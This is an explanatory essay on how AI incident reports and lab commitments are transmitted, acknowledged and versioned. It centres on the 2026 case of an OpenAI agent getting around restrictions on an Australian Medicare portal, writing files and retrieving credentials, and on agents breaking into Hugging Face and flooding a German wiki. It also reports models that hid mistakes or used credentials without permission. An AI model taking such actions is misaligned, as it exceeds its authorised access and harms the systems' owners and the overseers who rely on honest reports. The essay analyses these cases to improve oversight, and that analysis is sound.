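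A rule modelled on NIS2 would require someone to read each report and write useful feedback within about a day. During a large incident, that might keep the few people who understand the problem from working on it. An automatic receipt avoids this problem but doesn't assure L that anyone has read the report. A reasonable compromise would be an automatic receipt for every report, plus a reply from a named official for incidents with a two-day or 24-hour deadline, where an unread report does the most harm.

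Regulators may also worry that L will treat a receipt as approval. After a second break-in, L could tell a court that the AI Office had accepted its account of the first one and asked for no further measures. Careful wording can remove most of this risk. The European Commission's form for high-risk systems already includes a statement that submitting a report does not mean the authority has found it complete or accurate. A receipt could repeat this and otherwise contain only the report's number, version, hash and time of arrival. Feedback like that given under NIS2 carries more risk, because an official who writes that L's measures "look sensible" has expressed an opinion on them.

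Withholding receipts does not remove the risk either, because Cal OES must review every developer's report, and L could just as well argue that Cal OES read report 17 and had no objection. Sending a dated receipt that disclaims any judgement would protect Cal OES better than sending none.

If a report counted only once the agency acknowledged it, a weekend portal failure would make L late through no fault of its own, and an agency could put off its own deadlines by not replying. If a report counted as soon as L sent it, L could send one email to an old address and stop. A better rule would count the first copy sent to the official address, provided L keeps resending until it gets an acknowledgement and switches to a second official route after a fixed time. The agency would have to publish both routes and acknowledge whatever arrives through either. L could then meet its deadline by its own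 actions, and G would still be very likely to get the report.

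## How incident notices travelled in 2026

Australia had no dedicated rule on reporting AI incidents when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites in June 2026. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to tell the government, whom to write to and how much to include. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age used them to build a timeline that shows how long each step took.

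### The Medicare notice

According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got around restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals for Australia's national health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the website.

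OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which led it to begin searching the records of earlier tests for other victims. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. The table breaks down the time until the Prime Minister's office heard of it, with all times in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Delay | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
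| Detection | Intrusion, 19 June, between 4 and 5 am | OpenAI has documented it, 12 August | At most 54 days |
| Decision to tell | 12 August | OpenAI sends an email, 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| Delivery | 10 September | 10 September | None reported |
| Reading | 10 September, 2.42 am | Agency staff see the email, 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35½ hours |
| Internal escalation | 11 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident, nine days after the email | About 8 days |

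83 of the 92 days had passed before OpenAI sent anything. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day higher because it counts from 18 June, the date in California, to 10 September, the date in Australia. Measured in either time zone alone, the gap is just under 83 days.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the second delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Waiting did little to help the Australians. If OpenAI had sent a short preliminary notice on 12 August and everything afterwards had taken just as long, the Prime Minister's office would have known on 21 August instead of 19 September, and OpenAI could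 have sent the details later. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting.

The email went to an address where Services Australia collects tip-offs from the public about security holes. It was mid-morning in California and the middle of the night in Canberra. Staff checked the inbox once a day. Gallagher admitted that the agency could handle the inbox better and said it attracts hoaxes. The email waited half a day longer than the maximum of about 24 hours that a daily check should allow, so on the Thursday staff either overlooked it or checked the inbox at an unusual hour.

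After seeing the email, the staff treated it as a tip about a weakness, as OpenAI had presented it. On Monday 14 September they began to check whether the "security vulnerability" was real, and the agency's head of information security first warned other executives. On Tuesday they confirmed the vulnerability with the help of specialists who test systems by attacking them, and the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute four days later.

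This was fairly prompt for a tip from a stranger. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had been inside the server, so it was urgent to find out what the model had read, taken or left behind. If the email had opened with a plain sentence such as "our system broke into yours on 19 June", it might have gone to different people on the Friday. The agency had reason to be careful, since anybody can write an email in OpenAI's name, but a telephone call to the company would have established whether the email was genuine sooner than two days of testing.

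### Whether anyone acknowledged it

Nobody seems to have replied to the notice for twelve days. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI on 22 September, to ask for details. An automatic reply may have been sent earlier, but it would have been the weakest kind of receipt.

OpenAI therefore could not tell from the silence what had happened to its email. The email was unread on the first day, and from the Friday afternoon it had been read and was under investigation, but the silence would have been the same if it had been lost or deleted as a hoax. Under the resending routine, OpenAI would have sent the email again after a day and, after two or three failures, tried another route such as the Australian Signals Directorate, which might then have known of the intrusion several days earlier. If OpenAI did send reminders, they brought no contact before 22 September from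 the agency it had emailed.

If OpenAI's email had been lost, Australia might never have found out about the intrusion, because Services Australia was not expecting a report and had no reason to notice that one was missing. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written.

The same risk applies to OpenAI's other notices. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If it had sent each one a single email, and ordinary email lost 1.5 per cent of messages, as in the old experiment at the University of New South Wales, the chance that all 100 arrived would be about 22 per cent. A company that sends this many notices without collecting acknowledgements should expect that at least one affected organisation hasn't received its notice.

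### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI described the intrusion in its email of 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York on 24 September, and OpenAI described it again in a public apology on 28 September. The three accounts agree that nobody has found evidence of access to patients' records, but differ on other points.

The first is whether the agent wrote files. In the email, OpenAI wrote that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Two weeks later, Albanese attributed the claim that the agent wrote files to Services Australia, and Tom's Hardware described the claim as still under investigation. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that the model "wrote files". The company and the agency therefore never disputed that the model wrote something, although it may have written more than the one small test file. News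 readers in late September knew less about this than the agency's security staff had known for two weeks.

A more serious difference concerns credentials, the passwords and keys that open a system. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. According to IT-Online's summary of the later statement, the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". OpenAI could have been honest both times, because a company may find in the third week of September what it had missed in the first. But an administrator who read the statement should have replaced passwords that day, and the email gave no special reason to do so. Anyone who had the email needed to be told directly that its sentence about credentials was no longer correct. A public apology does this poorly, since an administrator may not read it as a correction.

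The accounts of other websites changed as well. At the time of the announcement, Information Age reported that agents might have interacted with three more, and Marles said that these contacts appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI described something less tidy:

- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried to bypass access controls and failed. What they downloaded appears to have been public.
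- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model had used a public mapping tool and received some of the system's configuration and operating logs along with the statistics.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had queried a reporting system with an access key that someone had left exposed. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible.

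By the hearing on 6 October, the total was five or more federal and state websites. Marles had spoken before the investigation was complete, which OpenAI had been reluctant to do in August. A preliminary statement does less harm if it is labelled as preliminary and the same people receive the correction.

### Who would publish first

The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They had some reason to worry, because OpenAI published six reports on misbehaving models on 16 September, the day after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability and about three days before the Prime Minister's office knew of it. The Medicare case was not among them, but if OpenAI had included it, Albanese could have learnt from journalists that an AI agent had been inside a Medicare system.

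This resembles the problem of a joint warning that two parties want to publish at the same hour, but it is easier to solve because the only requirement was that the government announce first. OpenAI could have promised to stay silent until it saw the government's announcement. That promise works over any channel, however unreliable, because the only possible failure is that OpenAI waits longer than necessary. However, the government could then keep the matter quiet indefinitely. To prevent this, the two could agree in writing on a final date after which OpenAI may publish regardless. The government would know when that date had arrived without any further message.

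The government went public first. OpenAI answered journalists' questions the same day and published its own account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), four days later.

### Two halves of the Hugging Face record

In the Medicare case, OpenAI held a record that named the victim, and the victim knew nothing. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion into its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done during a test but had not yet connected them to the intrusion. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out.

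Neither side knew that the other had a record, so neither could look up the other's incident number. In such a case, matching the records depends on details that each side's computers stored independently.

| Detail | In the victim's logs | In the lab's logs | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When each request arrived | When each agent acted | The clocks may differ |
| Network address | Where the request came from | Which addresses the tests used | Agents may go through someone else's service |
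| Content | The text of the request | The text the agent sent | Many visitors send the same ordinary requests |
| Files left behind | The file, or its hash | The file the agent produced | An agent may have deleted or altered its copy |

Timestamps can help a lab check whether its agents were involved in an intrusion. Suppose the victim's log lists 20 suspicious requests, timed to the second, and the lab's agents contacted the same site in 5 per cent of all seconds that day. If the agents had nothing to do with the intrusion and the times were independent, the chance that all 20 requests would coincide with agent activity is 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. If the clocks may be up to ten minutes apart, the lab has to try about 1,200 one-second shifts, which raises the chance of a false match to about one in 10²³. Real traffic comes in bursts, so the true chance is much higher, but a few distinctive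 requests or one matching hash would make up for the weaker timing evidence.

Addresses are less dependable. In one of the Australian cases, OpenAI's agents fetched data through browsing and download services run by other companies. The website's log would show those companies' addresses, and anyone tracing the requests would have to ask them for their logs too.

The victim's details also narrow the lab's search considerably. Information Age reports that OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using some 7,000 processors and costing more than 500,000 US dollars a day. The review goes back to November 2025. If the data were spread evenly over those eleven months, an organisation that could name the hour of a suspected intrusion would reduce the search to about six terabytes, roughly one part in 8,000. The victim would need to share only the suspicious lines from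 its logs.

Publishing a notice, as Hugging Face did, has an advantage over email when the other party is unknown, because it needs no address. But other attackers read it, it may alarm customers, and it reaches the responsible lab only if somebody there is looking. A government agency that finds a strange intrusion could instead send the details privately to each large lab, which would take only a handful of messages. The labs would have to search their records and reply even when they found nothing, since otherwise the agency could not tell whether a silent lab had searched.

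This only works if the victim notices the incident. Services Australia apparently had not, and Information Age reports that OpenAI had to look back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" to find the case. When neither side suspects anything, the lab is more likely to find out, because it has records of what its agents tried to do.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not report

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks but said nothing publicly while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

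According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly. Hugging Face had gone through the usual procedure for security incidents, but OpenAI treated the wiki as a research finding about misalignment, its term for models acting against their intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

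OpenAI's account did not satisfy critics. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems, responded that the technology should meet the standards that apply to other high-risk scientific research. The Next Web disputed the suggestion that no standard existed, because OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines. But the outlet conceded that a dormant wiki full of posts does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories of harm. OpenAI's account is correct on this point, and the European rules have the same gap.

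The first reason is weak because it does not address the wiki's owner. Whether an event counts as a security incident may decide whether a regulator needs a report, but the owner had thousands of posts to remove whatever OpenAI called the event. Nor does it help the owner that researchers had already read about similar behaviour elsewhere. The company's record since July also makes its judgement harder to trust. NDTV notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months late.

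### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. It lets any employee flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. They assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News describes in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

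| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside | No fixed time |

Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible" for incidents on the slow track. The company has said that the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case presumably would have too. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that a published report covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

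OpenAI set targets because its earlier disclosures had been irregular. In a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, it explained that it had often waited until it could collect several cases into one report, or had added them to the documents that accompany a new model. The six reports it released with the framework describe models that hid mistakes, used credentials without permission or put files on the internet unasked. They also show how long disclosure could take, since the earliest case dates from October 2025, some eleven months before the public read about it. Under the framework, OpenAI plans to publish even before it has fully explained or fixed a problem.

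These are targets for telling the public, and a fixed one could do damage while somebody else's system is still open to attack. That is a reason to set a deadline for a case in which a model only misled its tester but not for a break-in at a government agency. If OpenAI had put the Medicare case on the 12-day track and counted from 12 August, it would have published on 28 August, 13 days before it wrote to Services Australia. Anyone could then have read about the hole in the portal before the people who ran it knew.

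The slow track needs a deadline for the private notice to the affected organisation. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI披露六起模型“错位”事件，发布系统性披露框架*, security, legal and responsible-disclosure duties take precedence over OpenAI's disclosure framework when outsiders are involved. The timing of the private notice therefore depends on what those duties require.

OpenAI also makes all the decisions internally. If employees disagree about a case, the dispute goes to the company's safety advisory group and then to its leaders, some of whom had kept quiet about the wiki. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI has had no other cases or has decided not to publish them. The company described the six reports as an initial set. It plans to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is preparing proposals for reporting incidents to the US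 government.

### Telling others about their security holes

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets rules for privately reporting security holes that the company finds in other people's software. A security engineer reviews each finding before it goes out, and a manager keeps records and handles the correspondence. OpenAI will generally follow the recipient's procedure for receiving reports, and it prefers to use a dedicated security email address or a private report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

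By these rules the Medicare email went to a reasonable place, since Services Australia had set up that inbox for such tips. But the policy fits the case badly because it is written for researchers who find a flaw, whereas OpenAI's model had entered the system. A company reporting a flaw has time to check its findings first, because nothing has happened yet. After an intrusion, the owner may need to preserve logs that its system will soon overwrite, and each week the sender spends checking makes it less likely that the owner can save them.

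The policy has no step for an acknowledgement. OpenAI may turn to national cybersecurity bodies, or publish, if the recipient "may not be reachable or may not be responsive", but the policy doesn't set how long it must wait for a reply first. An employee who had heard nothing from Services Australia by 15 September would have found no instruction to telephone. OpenAI also makes no commitment on when it will publish and reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether. That flexibility is sensible for thousands of ordinary software bugs, some of which take months to repair, but it does much more harm when the sender caused the incident.

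### Promises and proposals

At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and listed changes OpenAI had made, including immediate notice to affected parties, regular updates, the review of tests back to November 2025 and extra monitoring while new models are in training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it should use several channels so that different parts of a government hear of an incident.

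Immediate notice would remove most of the 29 days, and writing to several offices would shorten the escalation. If OpenAI had copied its email to the Australian Signals Directorate, that agency could have known on 10 September instead of 15 September. Several offices may then open separate cases, so each copy should name the other recipients and carry the same reference number. Neither step would shorten the longest delay, the time before OpenAI noticed the incident, which depends on monitoring. So far these measures are the company's own undertakings, and no Australian law requires them.

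OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. On 10 November the government announced that it would introduce "Australian AI Standards" for frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the companies would have to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce these requirements. The standards and the regulator are still proposals. Information Age expects dedicated legislation in 2027 at the earliest.

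The parliamentary committee's final report, published later in November or at the start of December, makes 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. For frontier labs, it proposes active risk monitoring, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and outside evaluators who would work inside a lab with access like an employee's. If the deadline had been five days from awareness, as in the EU's Code for serious cybersecurity breaches, the Medicare email would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI sent it. The evaluators might also have seen the intrusion in the lab's records before OpenAI did, or at least known in August that a notice was overdue. A deadline for labs would not have changed what happened inside the government after 11 September. A separate taskforce led by the Prime Minister's department is reviewing the government's procedures.

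The committee also wants to extend "limited-use protections". When a company has to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. This gives a lab less reason to delay a report for four weeks while its lawyers revise it. The objection is that in a case like Medicare, investigators may find little independently. If the lab's email is the only reason anyone knows of an intrusion, they would struggle to show that their evidence came from somewhere else, and the protection could amount to immunity for any lab that reports. The agency's portal logs would be an independent source, provided that the email arrived before the agency deleted them.

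## Recording commitments and their changes

Jason Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately. People can check an incident report against server logs, but they can test a commitment like this only when the next incident happens, and by then they may disagree about what he promised. "Immediately" could mean right after the intrusion, after an engineer first suspects it, or after the company has documented it. In the Medicare case, the intrusion and its documentation were up to 54 days apart.

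L can file report 17 whether or not G agrees with it, but a commitment may need the other side's acceptance. For instance, L might promise G two weeks' warning before each release in exchange for G's promise to keep the warning confidential. L can also amend or withdraw a commitment, which changes what G is entitled to expect, whereas withdrawing a report does not undo the incident.

### What the record has to fix

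Suppose the whole record reads "L will give G two weeks' warning before each release". The table shows what is missing.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact text | G counts a trial with ten customers as a release, and L does not |
| Parties | H reads about the promise and expects a warning too |
| Start date | L releases a model three days after promising, and nobody knows whether it owed a warning |
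| Conditions | L skips a warning to fix an urgent fault, an exception G never heard of |
| Who may change it | L cuts the warning to one week, and G considers the change invalid |
| How L notifies a change, and when it takes effect | L puts the new text on its website while G waits for an email |

The last item matters most over a lossy channel. Suppose L emails G version 2, which cuts the warning before a release from two weeks to one, and the email gets lost. L then announces a release seven days ahead, and G concludes that L has broken its commitment. L can prevent this by giving two weeks' warning until it receives G's acknowledgement of version 2. If the acknowledgement gets lost, L gives more warning than version 2 requires, which doesn't harm G.

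Changing a commitment is harder when both sides have duties. Suppose version 2 also frees G to publish L's warnings. If G accepts and starts publishing at once, but its acceptance gets lost, L will think G has broken its commitment. G should therefore keep the warnings confidential until L confirms that the acceptance arrived. L's next warning can serve as confirmation if it is marked "given under version 2". Marking every message with the version it relies on also exposes a mismatch the first time either side uses an old version.

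### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Labs make many of their commitments to the public at large, so nobody in particular has to accept or acknowledge them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. First published in September 2023, it originally matched more capable models with stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

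Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Under the policy, if a model still in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general pledge. Anthropic now commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

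- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

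If Anthropic is level with a careless rival, neither commitment applies. Other promises changed too.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm | Delay in the two situations above |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |
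| Telling the US government | Anthropic notifies a relevant body if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No such item among the governance commitments |
| Publishing changes to the policy | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

An official who had saved only version 2.2 would be wrong on all four points in March 2026. The third error could be especially damaging because the official might take Anthropic's silence about a new model as a sign that the model needed no extra protection, an inference that version 3.0 does not support.

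The old pledge was also weaker than its opening sentence suggested. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace this exception to the 2023 text, which allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it. They also note that people still dispute how strong the pledge to pause ever was. Someone who had read only the 2023 policy would have overestimated the pledge well before version 3.0.

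Readers could also wrongly conclude that version 3.0 ruled out other pauses. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which the company said had been true all along. The addition does not commit Anthropic to any pause.

### Reasons and objections

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Second, American politics has turned against regulation. Third, a single company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements,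 and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest security standard "currently not possible".

A collective action problem lies behind these changes. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, also said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company would lose its credibility to talk about risks if it simply stopped training frontier models.

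Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepts that this logic works on its own terms, but he objects to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" commit to some practices alone. He thinks "will not" is more accurate. He is right about pausing, which any company can do. "Cannot" is fair for a security standard that nobody knows how to meet, though a company could still decline to build the models that need it.

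Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it more closely. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge would have attracted more attention than publishing a report that admits the danger and justifies going ahead. Other companies may also weaken their promises without offering anything in return. Anthropic offered, among other things, reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including models used only inside the company. It also kept its existing protections, but it still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer honesty about constraints to a pledge the company would not follow.

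That is a reasonable defence of the new text, but not of replacing the old one without notice. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so anyone relying on the pledge had no time to object or make other plans. A month's notice would have done the company little harm, since by its own account the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen.

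### How readers learn of a change

The version 3.0 changelog covers the rewrite in two sentences, one of which refers readers to the announcement. The announcement explains the company's thinking at length but never uses the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more direct in a separate post. Williams and Freund quote him as saying that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from implied commitments to pause.

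Anthropic's (2026) policy page provides a redline, a copy with every change marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been hard to use, with nearly every line marked. A list of the old promises showing which ones Anthropic had kept, weakened or dropped would have served readers better. Anthropic documented smaller revisions more fully. For example, the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, describes five changes and gives reasons for several.

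Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by comparing versions of the policy. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations, and that Anthropic doesn't explain these omissions in the policy. Readers can also find the changes to government notices and publication timing only by comparing versions, because neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions them. A program that saves the policy every day and compares hashes would detect a new file at once, but a person still has to read both versions, because the new text doesn't show which promises were dropped.

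Readers also have to check for new versions often. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one every 34 days on average. An official who read version 3.0 on the first day and next checked on the last would have missed the three versions in between. If L wants G to rely on its current policy, it should send G each new version and keep G's acknowledgement.

### The Code of Practice's rule for updates

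Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they assess and limit the most serious risks from their models. Under Measure 1.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), every update must include a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, updates are due once a year or whenever material changes occur. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example framework with separate sections for what triggers a review, what the review covers and the changelog.

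Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would only partly meet this standard. It has a number and a date, but the "how and why" are on a separate web page. A signature or log entry for the policy file would not cover that page, so Anthropic could later edit its explanation without affecting the signed record. Putting the explanation in the file would solve this.

However, Measure 1.3 may not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. The AI Office could therefore hold the current version of that framework and still learn from the press that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. An official who records a lab's promise should note which document and version it comes from.

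Measure 1.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. If L confirms an update on a Friday and releases a model the following Wednesday, the AI Office may still be working from the old version that day. A short delay is normal for a serious incident report, which describes something that has already happened, but a regulator that relies on a commitment needs to know about a change before the lab acts on it.

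### Which text, and what it means

If L and G disagree about whether L promised one week's warning or two, signed and dated versions of the commitment can settle the matter, as they do for incident reports. Comparing hashes won't help if both accept the same text but disagree about whether a trial with ten customers is a release.

People can have the same text of a commitment and still be unsure what it means, as happened with Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that compressing two years of AI progress into one could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, but did not settle whether a model would cross the threshold if progress stayed constant but would have been far slower without AI's help. In version 3.4, the company answered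 that it would not. Readers could use the version numbers only to tell when each answer was added to the text.

Even a date can be unclear. Anthropic's policy page describes a round of tests that finished three days after a three-month interval ended. The company counted this as falling short of the letter of its policy, but also called the definition of the interval ambiguous. In the next version, it clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months.

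Under the policy, Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpretation. That may be acceptable for a voluntary policy, but a regulator should not let a company decide the meaning of its own promise. L and G can avoid many disputes by recording a few worked examples, such as whether a free trial or a release in one country counts. They should also name a third party, such as a court or an arbitrator, to decide the remaining cases.

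Governments have the same difficulty. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said it valued the United States' use of the term, which stops short of adopting it.

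The two names may refer to the same meetings, in which case a shared reference number would be enough to match the records. But they could also support different agendas. A dialogue about superintelligence might leave out today's agents that break into websites, while a dialogue about AI would include them. Only the two governments can settle this, by agreeing on a list of topics. The date of the next exchange, which was due by November, is easier to confirm because both sides can tell whether officials have met, whatever they call the meeting.

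A commitment with a clear text and known signatories may still be unenforceable. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatures make it hard for a company to deny that it accepted the text. If a company never appoints an auditor, a journalist or shareholder can quote the promise it broke, but a court cannot order it to appoint one based on the accord alone.

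## Keeping the reporting channel working

Timers, receipts and version numbers help only if L has a working address for G and somebody at G is there to open the message. L and G have to arrange these things before an incident and keep checking them, because addresses go out of date while nobody has anything to report. If officials stay in a post for two years on average and leave at a steady rate, about 12 per cent of the names on a contact list are wrong after three months and about 39 per cent after a year.

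A better list names roles, such as "duty officer", and assigns at least two people to each. It also gives a telephone number for nights and weekends and a date for the next check. When G changes an address, it should keep the old one open until L has sent a test message to the new one and somebody has answered. The list also protects against impostors, because an official who gets a call at midnight about a rogue agent can hang up and call L back on the listed number.

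L also needs to know when to expect an answer to a message that arrives late on a Friday. Under EU rules on securities trades, an investment firm has two hours to confirm that it has received a client's written confirmation of a trade. If the document arrives in the last hour of the working day, the firm has until one hour after it opens on the next working day. Waiting that long would be too slow if an agent were still inside a hospital's computers, so G needs somebody on call at all hours for urgent reports.

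### Testing the line

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the American and Soviet leaders relied on intermediaries. The two governments opened a hotline between Washington and Moscow the next year. It carried printed messages because both governments feared that a leader might misread the other's tone of voice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985), an Associated Press report, the Pentagon sent a test message every even hour and the Soviets sent one every odd hour, day and night.

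When test messages follow a schedule, a missing message can reveal a fault. Suppose the line from Washington to Moscow breaks just after the noon test, while the other direction still works. Moscow receives nothing at two o'clock and can report this in its own message at three. Washington, which could not have detected the fault alone, learns of it within about three hours.

The texts tested people as well as machines. The two sides had agreed to avoid politics, so the Pentagon sent the rules of golf, which Soviet translators found difficult because the Soviets did not play the game. The Soviets replied with passages about the machines of the ancient world. L and G can choose among several kinds of test, but each misses some faults.

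| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic message with an automatic reply | A dead address or a broken server | An empty office |
| Message that a person must answer | Missing or untrained staff | Staff who do not know whom to tell |
| Exercise with a fictional incident | A report stuck between departments | Staff who would stall over a real incident |

An automatic test every working day would reveal a dead address in time for most deadlines but would also produce false alarms. If the channel loses one message in ten in each direction, about 48 of 250 daily tests fail by chance. L can repeat a failed test twice, an hour apart, and raise the alarm only if all three attempts fail. If losses are independent, that leaves about two false alarms a year and delays a real alarm by only a few hours.

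### Fixed formats and a staffed desk

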